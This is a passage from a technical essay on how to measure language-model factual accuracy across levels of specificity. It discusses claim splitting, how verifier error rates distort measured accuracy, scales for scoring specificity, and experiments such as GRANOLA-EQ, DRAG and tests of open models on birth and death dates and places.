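One of their examples is a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins. A splitter might extract the claims that he was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he had this role on Apollo 11, and that he had it on Apollo 11 in 1969. Each claim implies the ones before it, so Core can keep only one. It keeps the last, which has the highest weight because it is the hardest to guess. Of the five claims about Claire Aubert's birth, Core would keep the city and the full date, for a score of 50%.

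Core's selection works well against padding, but it removes the coarser levels that a specificity ladder needs. After the selection, an answer with the right year and the wrong day looks the same as one with the wrong century. A tester could use Core to compare different facts and score the levels of each fact separately.

In ordinary answers, the effect on the total score may be small. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) applied Core to biographies by 12 models. Core reduced the average number of claims per biography from 43 to 24, but the average score only fell from 33.0% to 32.3%. The claims that Core removed were therefore about as accurate as those it kept. The effect on general claims alone could still be larger, since both averages cover all kinds of claim.

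### Adding the missing context

Rewriting claims to stand alone can change their scores much more. In the same study, Wanner and colleagues tried several ways of splitting the biographies, adding context and checking the results. Average scores for the same texts ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%. The highest score came from adding context before splitting and giving the verifier that context too. Adding context before splitting can repeat the same facts about a person across many claims.

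Some claims fail only because they lack a name. The verifier rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted it once "Susan Sarandon" replaced "She". Other claims pass only because they are vague. The verifier accepted "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor", which is true of some sitcoms, but rejected the rewritten claim, which named *The Matt Payne Show*. When Wanner and colleagues compared short claims with their rewritten versions, 16% of verdicts changed from false to true and 3% from true to false.

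The context added to a claim can itself be wrong. In one example, the verifier rejected the true claim that Prince Daniel belongs to the Swedish royal family. It then accepted a rewritten version that described him as "a sibling of Prince Carl Philip", although he is Carl Philip's brother-in-law. The added context corrected the verdict on the general claim but introduced a false detail that the verifier missed. To reduce this kind of confusion, DnDScore gives the verifier both versions and asks only about the short one.

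It is hard to tell from a claim alone whether it needs more context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim seems complete, but a search might show that he opposes regulation in another industry. Another example, "The court helped secure Bush's presidency", doesn't name the court, but only one fits. They therefore propose adding as much context as possible and checking the claim with and without it. If the verdict changes, the missing context matters.

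The right amount of context may also depend on the verifier. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) argues that a splitter should produce claims suited to the particular verifier that will label them. This is a problem for a study of specificity, because a splitter that adds or removes details to help the verifier also changes how specific the claims are.

### Deciding what counts as wrong

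A claim without support may be false, or the verifier may not have found the evidence. How researchers count such claims can affect measured accuracy more than any other choice. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left 42% undecided. Accuracy is 55% if undecided claims count as wrong, and 95% (176 of 185) if they are left out.

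Researchers label claims in different ways. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) separates supported claims, contradicted claims and those with too little evidence, while *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four labels: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. In both, only "supported" counts in a claim's favor. Dentan and colleagues began with a neutral label but dropped it because it caused most of the disagreements between annotators. They then had two language models label every claim as correct or incorrect, and discarded the 24% of answers on which the models disagreed about at least one claim. The discarded answers had more claims on average, and if they also had more of the difficult details, the remaining answers would understate how much accuracy falls from general claims to specific details.

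Treating undecided claims as wrong probably makes details seem less accurate than they are, because reference works leave out many details. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, searched the rest of the web, and found that three were true. One of the three gave the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Google Books listed but Wikipedia didn't mention. The 10% rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 30 claims, and they didn't report it separately for general claims and details.

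General claims can also go undecided. One claim in Song and colleagues' sample mentioned "a systematic review" published in a certain journal in 2019, without enough information to identify it. The choice of source affects the "supported" and "unsupported" labels differently. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with searches of Wikipedia. Its counts per answer correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims.

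Checking a number requires a rule for how close it must be to the true value. Dentan and colleagues require exact values for dates, rankings and quantities below 100. For larger quantities such as populations and areas, they accept an error of up to 10% if the answer includes a word like "around". If the true population is 64.5 million, "around 68 million" is correct and "68 million" is wrong. This makes sense because "around" makes the claim less specific. A 10% tolerance would be useless for years, since it would accept 1766 as the date of a book from 1962. But dates and populations are then checked by different standards, which matters when a tester compares accuracy on the two.

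Checkers also need a rule for details attached to a false claim. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia lists a television programme she never appeared in, as far as Wikipedia shows. The splitter also extracted the claim that the programme is a TV show, which is true but no longer relevant. Annotators labelled such claims "irrelevant", but they still count against the score in the published percentages. Without them, ChatGPT's score would be 64.5% instead of 58.3%. Dentan and colleagues label such details incorrect.

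The rule can determine the size of a gradient. Suppose 100 answers name the university where someone studied, and 80 are right. Each also gives a graduation year, which is right in 60 of those 80 answers. In the 20 answers that name the wrong university, the person never attended it, so there is no correct year. If the tester counts those years as wrong, accuracy falls from 80% for universities to 60% for years. If the tester leaves them out, it falls to 75%. The 60% measures how often readers can rely on the year, while the 75% is a better measure of how hard the year is for the model, because mistakes about the university don't affect it.

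### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

Even with settled rules, a verifier makes mistakes, and its error rates may differ between general claims and details. Suppose 90% of the claims of each kind are true, and the verifier accepts 95% of the true general claims but only 80% of the true details, because its sources often leave details out. Suppose it also accepts 10% of the false claims of either kind.

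| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General claims | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 | 86.5% |
| Details | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 | 73.0% |

The measured accuracy falls by 13.5 percentage points, though the true accuracy is the same. In general, if p is the true accuracy, a is the share of true claims that the verifier accepts and b is the share of false claims that it accepts, then

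measured accuracy = a × p + b × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (measured accuracy − b) / (a − b)

For general claims this is (0.865 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 0.90, and for details it is (0.73 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.90. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction requires a to be larger than b, meaning the verifier accepts true claims more often than false ones.

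A verifier's errors can also hide a real fall in accuracy from general claims to details. Suppose 90% of general claims and 80% of details are true, and the verifier accepts 95% of the true claims of both kinds. Suppose it also accepts 10% of false general claims but 50% of false details, perhaps because a wrong date often appears near the right name. The measured accuracy is then 86.5% for general claims and 86% for details.

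When a and b are the same for both kinds of claim, a verifier shrinks a real difference in accuracy but can't create one. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (a − b).

We can estimate a and b from figures reported by Goren and colleagues. They compared their verifier, an open model that searches Wikipedia, with their own labels on 500 claims, of which 273 were true and 227 false. The verifier accepted 90.5% of the true claims (its recall), so a is 0.905. Of the claims it accepted, 92.2% were true (its precision). It therefore accepted about 247 true claims and 21 false ones, so b is 21/227, or about 9%. If the same rates applied at every level of detail, a true fall of 20 points would appear as a fall of about 16.

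The verifier's precision and recall may not apply at every level of detail. Goren and colleagues sampled claims at all levels but give only the overall figures. The overall result also looks more accurate than the individual labels. The verifier accepted 268 claims, or 53.6%, close to the true 54.6%, because its 26 wrong rejections nearly balanced its 21 wrong acceptances. If most of the wrong rejections were details and most of the wrong acceptances were general claims, the total would still look right, but the measured change in accuracy from general claims to details would be badly wrong.

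Min and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested programs as verifiers. ChatGPT, given passages from Wikipedia, classified individual claims more accurately than a smaller model combined with a second test. But most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so it overestimated InstructGPT's score by 5 percentage points and its own by 7. The smaller model with the second test came within 1.5 points of the human verifiers' scores for both models, because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections largely cancelled out. That may be good enough for ranking models by total score, but to compare general claims with details, the mistakes would have to cancel within each group.

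Testers can correct for this by having people label a sample of general claims and a sample of details, then estimating a and b separately for each. The samples need to be large. If a tester checks 200 true details and the verifier accepts 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval for a runs from about 74% to 86%. With a measured accuracy of 73% and b at 10%, the corrected accuracy of the details could then be between 83% and 98%. If general claims are 90% accurate, the details could be just as accurate or several points less accurate.

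Human labels have limits too. Pairs of annotators in Min and colleagues' study agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system that wrote the biographies. About 70% of their disagreements were over debatable claims, such as whether Chadwick Boseman, an actor who once produced a music video, "was a producer". A more careful search for evidence would not settle disputes like this, because they are about how broadly to apply a general word.

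## Scoring how specific a claim is

To measure separate error rates for general claims and details, a tester first has to sort the claims. Anyone can sort eight claims about Kuhn's book by eye, but a study of thousands needs a rule that different people can apply with the same result. Preferably the rule gives a number, because "general" and "detail" are ends of a scale. Researchers could use labels for kinds of fact, positions on a ladder from general to specific, counts of the possibilities a claim leaves open, or scores from a program trained on hierarchies of words. These methods can give different results for which of two claims is more specific.

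### Labels by kind

The simplest method is to label each claim as a theme, a name, a date, a quantity or a reference. In the answer about Kuhn, claim 1 is a theme, claim 4 a name, claims 3 and 6 dates, and claim 8 a reference. Annotators need little training, and questions written from templates come already labeled. Yona and colleagues built the 12,452 questions in GRANOLA-EQ from 16 templates, such as "Who founded [X]?" and "Where was [X] educated?"

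These labels don't rank the kinds by specificity, so they can't be used to decide whether a publisher's name is more specific than a year. They also give "1962" and "the twentieth century" the same label. Even a question built from a template can have answers of different kinds. The accepted answers for where Toby Shapshak was educated go from an institution (Rhodes University) to a city (Makhanda, South Africa) to a country (South Africa).

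### Positions on a ladder

A specificity ladder does give an order. In the scoring method of Yona and colleagues, called GRANOLA QA (for "granularity of labels"), a program compares a model's answer with each rung, starting from the finest, and stops at the first one that shares enough words with it. If that is rung i, the answer scores

informativeness = exp(−λ(i − 1))

and if no rung matches, it scores 0. A separate accuracy score counts a match on any rung as correct. The constant λ sets how fast the reward falls. With λ at 0.5, the answers for Fiona Lewis's birthplace score 1 for Westcliff-on-Sea, 0.61 for Essex and 0.37 for England. With λ at 0, all three score 1.

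Which model scores higher can depend on λ. Suppose one model names the exact town correctly for 40% of people and is wrong about the rest, while another gives only counties and is right for 60%. The first averages 0.40 whatever λ is. The second averages 0.44 when λ is 0.3, but 0.36 when λ is 0.5.

The language model PaLM 2-L wrote the ladders from the original answers and short Wikidata descriptions. Yona and colleagues checked 358 of the generated answers, covering 124 of the questions, and found that all were true. But in 9% of cases the order was wrong, as when one ladder put "a public university" before "a public university in Utah". Another 6% were trivial, such as "a music label" for a question asking which music label represents a singer.

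A rung's number is also a poor unit of measurement. "An economist" is the second rung for the question of who August von Hayek's child was, and "Essex" is the second rung for the question about Fiona Lewis. Both score 0.61, although there are far more economists than towns in Essex. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) rescaled all the ladders to run from 1 (finest) to 4 (coarsest) and looked up "England". Of its 487 occurrences, 198 were at level 4, 160 at level 3, 114 at level 2.5 and 15 at level 1 or 2.

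Matching answers by shared words also introduces errors. Tilly Armstrong died in Carshalton, for which the borough-level answer is "London Borough of Sutton". The answer "London" shares a word with it, so it received credit for naming a borough.

Fixed ladders of levels avoid most of these problems. Ellinger and Groh use the same levels for every date (day, month, year, decade and century, with some in between, such as "spring 1879") and for every place (city, region, country and continent). In small checks by hand, their date program handled all 25 answers correctly, and their place program handled 21 of 25 correctly.

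Most claims are about neither dates nor places. For these, Goren and colleagues have a language model write a ladder by generalizing as little as possible at each step, from "was born in Warsaw, Poland" to "was born in Poland" to "was born in Europe". They inspected 582 steps and found that 96.2% were less specific than the step before and followed from it. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) uses a ladder with only three levels: the original claim, one coarser version, and leaving the claim out. This ladder is easy to build, but it can't show whether a model that got the day wrong had the month right or only the century.

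### Counting the possibilities

A more principled score measures how far a claim narrows the possibilities. Ellinger and Groh define the information gain of a level of detail as

G(level) = log(Ω_prior / Ω_level) / log(Ω_prior / Ω_finest)

where Ω_prior is the range of possibilities before anyone answers, Ω_level is the range that an answer at this level leaves open, and Ω_finest is the range that the finest answer leaves open. For dates, they start from a window of 1,000 years and treat a day as 1/365 of a year. Using natural logarithms:

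- day: log(365,000) / log(365,000) = 1
- year: log(1,000) / log(365,000) = 6.91 / 12.81 = 0.54
- century: log(10) / log(365,000) = 2.30 / 12.81 = 0.18

The table compares these values with the GRANOLA weights for a ladder with the same five rungs.

| Answer gives | Years left open | Information gain | GRANOLA weight (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1/365 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Month | 1/12 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
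| Year | 1 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Decade | 10 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Century | 100 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Narrowing a date from century to decade, or from decade to year, adds 0.18 to the score because each step divides the range by ten. Narrowing it from month to day adds 0.27 because that step divides the range by about 30. The formula has no λ, but the tester still has to choose the starting window. If everyone in the test was born in the same century, a 100-year window would be more realistic. Naming the year would then score 0.44, and naming only the century would score 0.

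Ellinger and Groh score how specific a place is by how many of the 1,092 cities in their data it leaves possible. On average, naming the continent leaves about 307 cities, naming the country leaves 32, and naming the region leaves 4. The scores are 0.18, 0.51 and 0.80, respectively. Because the scores are based on averages, naming Luxembourg scores the same as naming the United States.

The scores for dates and places are not on a common scale either, although both run from 0 to 1. A year scores 0.54 and a country 0.51, even though the year divides the possibilities by 1,000 and the country by only 34. This is because each score is relative to the most specific answer of its type, which is a day for dates and one of 1,092 cities for places, and there are far more possible days than cities.

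Goren and colleagues use one formula for every claim. They count how many people or things of the same type the claim would fit:

I = 1 − log(number that fit) / log(number of that type)

A language model turns the claim "Alan Turing was born in London" into two questions: how many people are there, and how many were born in London? Another program looks up the answers in Wikidata, which has 12,352,844 people, 20,313 of them born in London. The claim therefore scores 1 − ln(20,313)/ln(12,352,844) = 1 − 9.92/16.33 = 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28. "Is a person" fits everyone and scores 0, and a claim that fits only one person scores 1.

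This is Ellinger and Groh's formula with people in place of years or cities, and a single person as the finest level. It puts unrelated claims on a common scale, while a GRANOLA weight only ranks different versions of one answer. The weight that Jiang and colleagues use to remove padding is also the negative logarithm of a probability. They estimate that probability with a model trained to judge how likely one sentence is given another. Estimating it by counting words in ordinary text would be misleading, because people seldom write down what is obvious.

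The formula treats everyone in a group as equally likely, and it depends on what Wikidata records. To test the counts, Goren and colleagues had an AI agent with web access estimate them for 500 claims. About half of the Wikidata scores were within 0.05 of the agent's, but the average difference was 0.135, which is larger than the gap between "born in London" and "born in England". A person estimated the counts for 100 of the same claims, and the resulting scores were all within 0.05 of the agent's, so the discrepancies probably come from gaps in Wikidata. The correlation between the Wikidata scores and the agent's was 0.75, which makes the method good enough for averages over many claims but unreliable for a single claim.

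A bigger problem is that this measure can rank a theme as more specific than a detail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catalogue lists 10 million books. Ten of them argue that normal science alternates with revolutions, 10,000 come from the University of Chicago Press and 100,000 appeared in 1962. The theme then scores 0.86, the publisher 0.43 and the year 0.29. The theme scores highest because very few other books share it, even though it is the gist of Kuhn's book. As a result, researchers could find that accuracy rises with specificity when they sort claims by this score, but falls when they compare themes with dates in the same answers.

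### Granuscore

All the scores so far need a ladder or a count, but Granuscore, the program that Ellinger and colleagues describe, needs only the text. It uses an embedding, a list of numbers that places a word or phrase in a space where related meanings are usually close together.

*Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes retraining language models so that a term's position also reflects how general it is. The training groups related terms together and moves general terms towards the centre of a ball, so "sportsman" should end up closer to the centre than "skateboarder". The space inside the ball is hyperbolic, so the room available grows very quickly towards the edge. This suits a hierarchy, because each general term has many specific ones below it.

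Granuscore works in four steps:

1. It splits a sentence into noun phrases and other meaningful terms, and drops common words such as "the".
2. It measures how far each term is from the centre, and how close it is to 999 fixed reference terms picked at random from Wikidata.
3. A set of decision trees, trained on the GRANOLA-EQ ladders, turns these measurements into a score. The program then converts the score to a percentile among about 119,000 nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Low percentiles are fine and high ones coarse.
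4. It averages the scores of the terms in the sentence. For a longer text, it averages the lowest 80% of the sentence scores.

"Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Changing the city to California raises the score to 40, and changing it to the United States raises it to 55. "A skateboarder was born in the United States" scores 75.

Ellinger and colleagues tested Granuscore on ladders it had not seen in training. It correctly ordered two answers from the same ladder 89.03% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For answers from different ladders, such as "skateboarder" and "California", it was right 83.76% of the time. Distance from the embedding's centre alone achieved 87.86% and 80.82%, so most of the accuracy comes from the embedding. An ordinary embedding without the hierarchy reached at most about 71% and 68%.

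The result for pairs from different ladders is weaker evidence than it looks. The "right" order comes from each word's rung, so "California" counts as finer than "skateboarder" because it is nearer the top of its own ladder. But the same word can be on almost any rung, as "England" shows. The 83.76% therefore measures agreement with positions on ladders that a language model wrote, and the study didn't ask people to judge the same pairs.

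None of the 16 templates in GRANOLA-EQ asks for a date or a quantity, so the test doesn't show whether Granuscore can tell "1962" from "the 1960s". Granuscore also averages over all the terms in a sentence, so the name of the subject affects the score. Replacing "she" with "Claire Aubert", as a splitter does to make a claim stand alone, adds a very specific term without changing how precisely the claim gives her birthplace.

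### Granularity, length and amount of detail

Granularity is different from how much information a sentence contains. Ellinger and colleagues give the example of "The skateboarder won the competition", which a writer could extend with "and set a new record". The longer sentence contains more information, but "skateboarder" and "competition" are as coarse as before. In a study of accuracy, the extra words are another claim to check.

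A longer answer is not necessarily more specific. "Rock Records" is shorter than "a Taiwanese record label" but answers the same question more specifically. On the GRANOLA-EQ ladders, word count predicted which of two answers was more specific hardly better than chance, with 51.54% accuracy within a ladder and 50.49% across ladders.

Some rating scales combine these properties. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to rate the specificity of an argument from 1 to 5 by its clarity, detail and context. That may suit arguments, but a clear, well-explained sentence about the 1960s could outscore a bare "1962". If accuracy fell as the rating rose, it would be unclear whether more specific claims or longer explanations were responsible.

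For full-sentence answers, Ellinger and Groh found that word count matched human judgments of granularity better than Granuscore did. On 162 pairs of answers that people could rank or judge equal, Granuscore matched their judgments 58% of the time and word count 64%. Always answering "equal" would have scored 49%. Combining the two measures raised agreement to 70%, and a language model given the same instructions as the human judges reached 75%. Ellinger and Groh couldn't tell whether the extra words expressed finer distinctions or the judges mistook longer answers for finer ones.

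### How far people agree

Two annotators with excellent English made the human judgments in that comparison. They looked at 200 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair were to the same question, and ignored whether the answers were true. For each pair they chose one of five options: the first answer is finer-grained, the second is finer-grained, they are equally fine-grained, they can't be compared, or at least one declines to answer. Working separately, they agreed on 68% of the pairs.

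Some of that 68% agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula that corrects test scores for guessing. Chance agreement is about 29%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.29)/(1 − 0.29) = 0.55, which researchers usually call moderate. After discussing their disagreements, the annotators judged one answer more specific in 82 pairs and the two equally specific in 80. They couldn't compare the answers in 21 pairs, and in the remaining 17 at least one answer declined the question.

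Both answers in a pair responded to the same question, which made them easier to compare than a theme and a page number. Agreement would probably be lower for a comparison like that. It should be much higher for dates alone, because a day is clearly more specific than a year.

Putting claims in the wrong group usually makes the accuracy gap between general claims and details look smaller than it is. Suppose half of the claims are general and 90% accurate, and half are details and 70% accurate. If a rater puts 20% of each kind in the wrong group, regardless of whether they are true, the measured accuracies are 86% and 74%, so a real gap of 20 percentage points appears as 12. A rater who knows which claims are false could also create a gap where none exists, by scoring claims as more specific because they are false. Raters should therefore score specificity before they see the verifier's labels.

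A reported drop in accuracy of a few points between neighbouring levels of specificity means little if it depends on one person's ratings of free text. It is more convincing if it also appears with a second rater's scores and after removing the pairs of claims that people can't compare.

### Choosing a scale

The right scale depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Question | Suitable scale |
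|---|---|
| How much accuracy does a model lose between the year and the day? | A fixed ladder, with accuracy reported separately at each level |
| How much information does a coarser answer keep? | Information gain for dates or for places; Goren and colleagues' count for mixed claims |
| Which kinds of fact does a model get wrong most often? | Labels by kind, with the level of detail recorded within each kind |
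| Has a model started to give coarser answers in free text? | A language model as judge, or Granuscore combined with word count, checked against human ratings |

Most studies of accuracy should use a fixed ladder where one exists, because its order is undisputed and it needs no weights. Weights such as λ help decide whether a coarser answer was worth giving, but they combine correctness with a judgment about value. Ellinger and Groh's overall grade also combines the two, since the score is the information gain for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. A tester who reports only that grade can't show how accuracy changes with specificity.

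A tester who plots accuracy against information scores still has to correct for guessing, because claims with higher scores are harder to guess.

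## Testing one fact at several levels of detail

With a fixed ladder, a tester can measure how accuracy changes with detail without comparing different facts. The test has three steps:

1. Ask a model for a fact, such as the date of someone's death.
2. Parse the answer, which means finding the date or place in it and working out the coarser versions that it implies.
3. Compare each version with the correct answer at the same level.

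Testing a date at several levels of detail shows how far off a wrong answer is. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model that Ellinger and Groh tested, gave 20 April 1991 for the death of the film director David Lean, who died on 16 April 1991. It gave 29 January 1898 for the birth of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born on 29 April 1893.

| Level | Lean's death | Urey's birth |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Wrong | Wrong |
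| Month | Right (April 1991) | Wrong |
| Year | Right (1991) | Wrong |
| Decade | Right (1990s) | Right (1890s) |
| Century | Right | Right |

A tester who marked only full dates would treat these errors as equal, though one is off by four days and the other by nearly five years. The levels still measure distance only roughly, since a model that answered 1889 for an event in 1890 would get both the decade and the year wrong, even though the two years are adjacent.

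Accuracy at a level is the share of all answers that are right at that level. Every level comes from the same answer, so accuracy can't rise as the levels get more specific. A measured rise would point to a fault in the parser.

### GRANOLA-EQ and the answers models volunteer

An early large test used GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions that Yona and colleagues published in 2024, each with accepted answers ranging from specific to general. They tested two sizes of PaLM 2, then a leading Google model, without letting it search. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word or part of a word, the larger version gave the most specific accepted answer to 49.5% of the questions. Accepting less specific answers as well raised the total by 5.6 percentage points, to 55.1%. The gain was about as small when the instructions allowed the model to reply "I don't know".

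The 5.6% is roughly how often the model itself gave a coarser answer. It doesn't measure how much correct information the wrong answers contained, because Yona and colleagues matched answers to levels of detail by shared words. If someone was born in Berlin, the answer "Hamburg" gets no credit for being in Germany. To find out how often a wrong detail implied a correct coarser fact, a tester has to derive the coarser fact from the answer.

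Models seem to favor specific answers even about people who never appeared in their training text. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) studied this in Pythia, a family of older open models whose training text is public. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but assert only what they have grounds for. A speaker who is unsure exactly where a cyclist was born might therefore name only the country.

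Srinivas and colleagues replaced the subjects of known facts with invented names of a similar kind, most of which appeared no more than twice in the training text. A simple classifier could usually tell the real names from the invented ones using the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a name. Another could predict whether the model was about to give a specific or a general answer. Yet the models strongly favored specific answers for both kinds of name, even when a correct general one was available. They conclude that the models have the information needed to be less specific but don't use it. Current chatbots may behave differently, because the Pythia models were not trained to answer questions and some of the general alternatives, such as "his hometown", convey almost no information.

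### Combining several answers with DRAG

Yona and colleagues also looked for a way to get coarser answers out of the same models. Their method, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), has two stages:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness in its choice of words for the answers to differ.
2. Give the answers to a language model and ask for the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common.

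The three sampled birth dates for Mark Bils agree only on the year, so the second stage should return "1958". The year is correct, but all three full dates are wrong because he was born on 1 December. Taking the most common answer would not have helped, since no date occurs twice. Even when one answer is more common than the others, DRAG can return something coarser. In the instructions for the second stage, for example, the right result for Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin is Germany. Using more samples or more randomness makes disagreement more likely and the final answer coarser.

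The Bils example only illustrates the method, since GRANOLA-EQ has no questions about dates.

With DRAG, accepting coarser answers added nearly 20 percentage points to accuracy, compared with about 5 for ordinary answers. The nearly 20-point gain comes from marking the same DRAG answers less strictly, and it is larger than DRAG's improvement over greedy decoding. For the smaller PaLM 2 model, greedy decoding answered 50% of the questions wrongly. DRAG answered about 36% wrongly and declined about 7%, leaving about 57% right at some level, up from 50%. About 20% of DRAG's answers were correct but coarse, compared with 5% for greedy decoding. The share that was right at the finest level therefore fell from about 45% to 37%, so DRAG must have coarsened or withheld some answers that had been fully right.

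Yona and colleagues then sorted the questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. With DRAG, accuracy at the finest level of detail fell steeply as subjects became more obscure. When a correct answer at any level counted, accuracy levelled off with DRAG but not with greedy decoding. They conclude that the model knew obscure subjects in less detail, although a test of exact answers would have suggested it knew nothing about them.

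Yona and colleagues acknowledge that coarse answers are easier to guess but did not correct for lucky guesses, so the plateau may overstate what the model had learnt about these subjects.

### Dates and places for 1,640 well-known people

Ellinger and Groh used fixed levels of detail and a parser that derives the coarser facts that each answer implies. They started from a Wikipedia list of people whose biographies an encyclopedia should have, and kept the 1,640 for whom Wikidata had suitable dates and places. They asked when and where each person was born and died. They set aside a tenth of the people for testing, and their percentages correspond to 318 questions about dates and 254 about places.

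The researchers tested four open models without search: LFM2.5-1.2B, Ministral 3 3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The researchers then cut each model's answers to one fixed level of detail, such as the year, and marked them again. They left coarser answers unchanged.

| Model | Dates, as given | Dates, after cutting | Places, as given | Places, after cutting |
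|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 13.84% | 87.11% (century) | 31.10% | 58.66% (country) |
| Ministral | 38.36% | 74.53% (year) | 44.09% | 63.78% (country) |
| Qwen | 61.01% | 83.96% (year) | 40.16% | 61.02% (country) |
| Gemma | 50.00% | 83.33% (year) | 59.45% | 59.45% (city, so no change) |

Removing detail from a correct answer can't make it wrong, so a rise in accuracy was expected, but the size of the rise matters. Ministral's score on dates nearly doubled. Among the answers marked wrong when judged in full, the year was right in 59% of Ministral's, 59% of Qwen's and 67% of Gemma's. A person who read these answers would usually have come away with the right year but the wrong day.

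Part of the rise may come from gaps in Wikidata, which records only a year or a century for many historical figures. Ellinger and Groh count any answer more precise than the recorded date as wrong, because they can't verify the extra detail. If Wikidata has only "1450" and a model answers "3 May 1450", they score the full date as wrong, even if it is true, but score it as right once it is cut to the year. The published percentages don't show how often this happened. This scoring rule could also help explain why Gemma did worse than the much smaller Qwen on dates as given but about equally well on years.

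The models' results after cutting can't be compared because the levels differ. Ellinger and Groh looked at the test results and chose the level with the highest average score for each model, where a correct answer scores its information gain and a wrong one loses a point. LFM's 87% looks like the best result only because it is for centuries, which are much easier to guess than years.

LFM's other levels can be estimated from that choice. A correct year earns 0.54, so if *a* is the accuracy on years and every answer names at least a year, the average score for years is

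0.54*a* − (1 − *a*) = 1.54*a* − 1

Cutting to the century scored 0.034, and no other level scored higher. LFM's accuracy on years was therefore at most about 67%, since 1.54 × 0.67 − 1 is about 0.03. The same calculation with 0.36 for a correct decade gives at most 76% for decades. LFM was right about the date as given 14% of the time and about the century 87% of the time, so its accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points between the century and the year. Because the figures for the decade and the year are only upper limits, they don't show where most of the fall occurred.

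Coarsening helped less with places. Three of the models gained between 20 and 28 percentage points when their answers were cut to the country, but were still right only about 60% of the time. The program that parses places also makes more mistakes than the one for dates, and an answer it couldn't fully resolve earned no credit. Gemma's score didn't change because cutting to the country would have lost more information than the extra correct answers were worth. Gemma may still have been better at countries than at cities. By the calculation used for LFM, its accuracy on countries could have been as high as 79%.

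Ellinger and Groh also tried DRAG on these questions, with 20 samples for each. Accuracy on dates rose from 61% to 71% for Qwen and from 50% to 63% for Gemma, but it fell from 38% to 23% for Ministral and from 14% to 9% for LFM. Questions a model declined to answer don't count as correct, which explains some of the fall. Small models can also fail at the second stage, when they have to combine the answers. Some of LFM's replies repeated the instructions instead.

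All these results are for people an encyclopedia is expected to cover, so accuracy would probably be lower at every level for less famous people. Each question also tests only one fact. In a long biography, a model selects which facts to include and may omit the dates it has the lowest confidence in. An early mistake may also cause later ones.

### Where 20 answers stop agreeing

To prepare training data, Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each question and found the finest level at which at least 16 of them agreed. If the 20 answers give different days but 18 of them give the year 1879, the level is the year. The tables below show their counts as shares of the questions on which a model's answers agreed at some level.

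| Dates | Day | Month | Year | Decade | Century | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 5% | 5% | 34% | 16% | 40% | 1,826 |
| Ministral | 30% | 14% | 40% | 8% | 8% | 1,815 |
| Qwen | 56% | 7% | 32% | 3% | 2% | 1,804 |
| Gemma | 59% | 12% | 25% | 2% | 2% | 2,238 |

| Places | City | Region | Country | Continent | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 7% | 8% | 51% | 34% | 844 |
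| Ministral | 10% | 12% | 45% | 33% | 592 |
| Qwen | 18% | 15% | 42% | 25% | 1,075 |
| Gemma | 64% | 12% | 18% | 5% | 1,996 |

As models get larger, their answers agree to a finer level of detail. LFM's answers agreed on at least the year for 44% of these dates, Ministral's for 84%, and Qwen's and Gemma's for about 95%. For places, agreement most often stopped at the country in the three smaller models and at the city in Gemma. Qwen was close to Gemma on dates but far behind it on places, so a model can be stable on one kind of detail and not on another.

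The shares leave out questions on which the answers didn't agree at any level (748 for LFM and 105 for Gemma, counting dates and places together). Ellinger and Groh also dropped answers they couldn't safely rewrite for training, which removed more places than dates. The shares are therefore better for comparing levels within a model than for estimating its overall knowledge.

Asking a model the same question 20 times can reveal the details that vary between answers, but not the false ones it gives every time. All 20 of Gemma's answers put Urey's birth in 1898, five years too late, and all 20 said that Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first president, died in Nairobi rather than Mombasa. Gemma's answers agreed on full dates slightly more often than Qwen's but were correct less often. When Ellinger and Groh scored the agreed dates on a separate set of people, taking off a point for each error, Qwen's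 averaged 0.45 and Gemma's 0.26.

### A gradual fall or a sudden one

Few of the answers in the first table stop agreeing at the month. Answers from Ministral, Qwen and Gemma stop agreeing there less often than at either the day or the year. Reference works seldom give a month and year without the day, so a model may learn either the full date or only the year. This would produce a sudden drop in accuracy on each fact, one of the patterns predicted in an earlier section.

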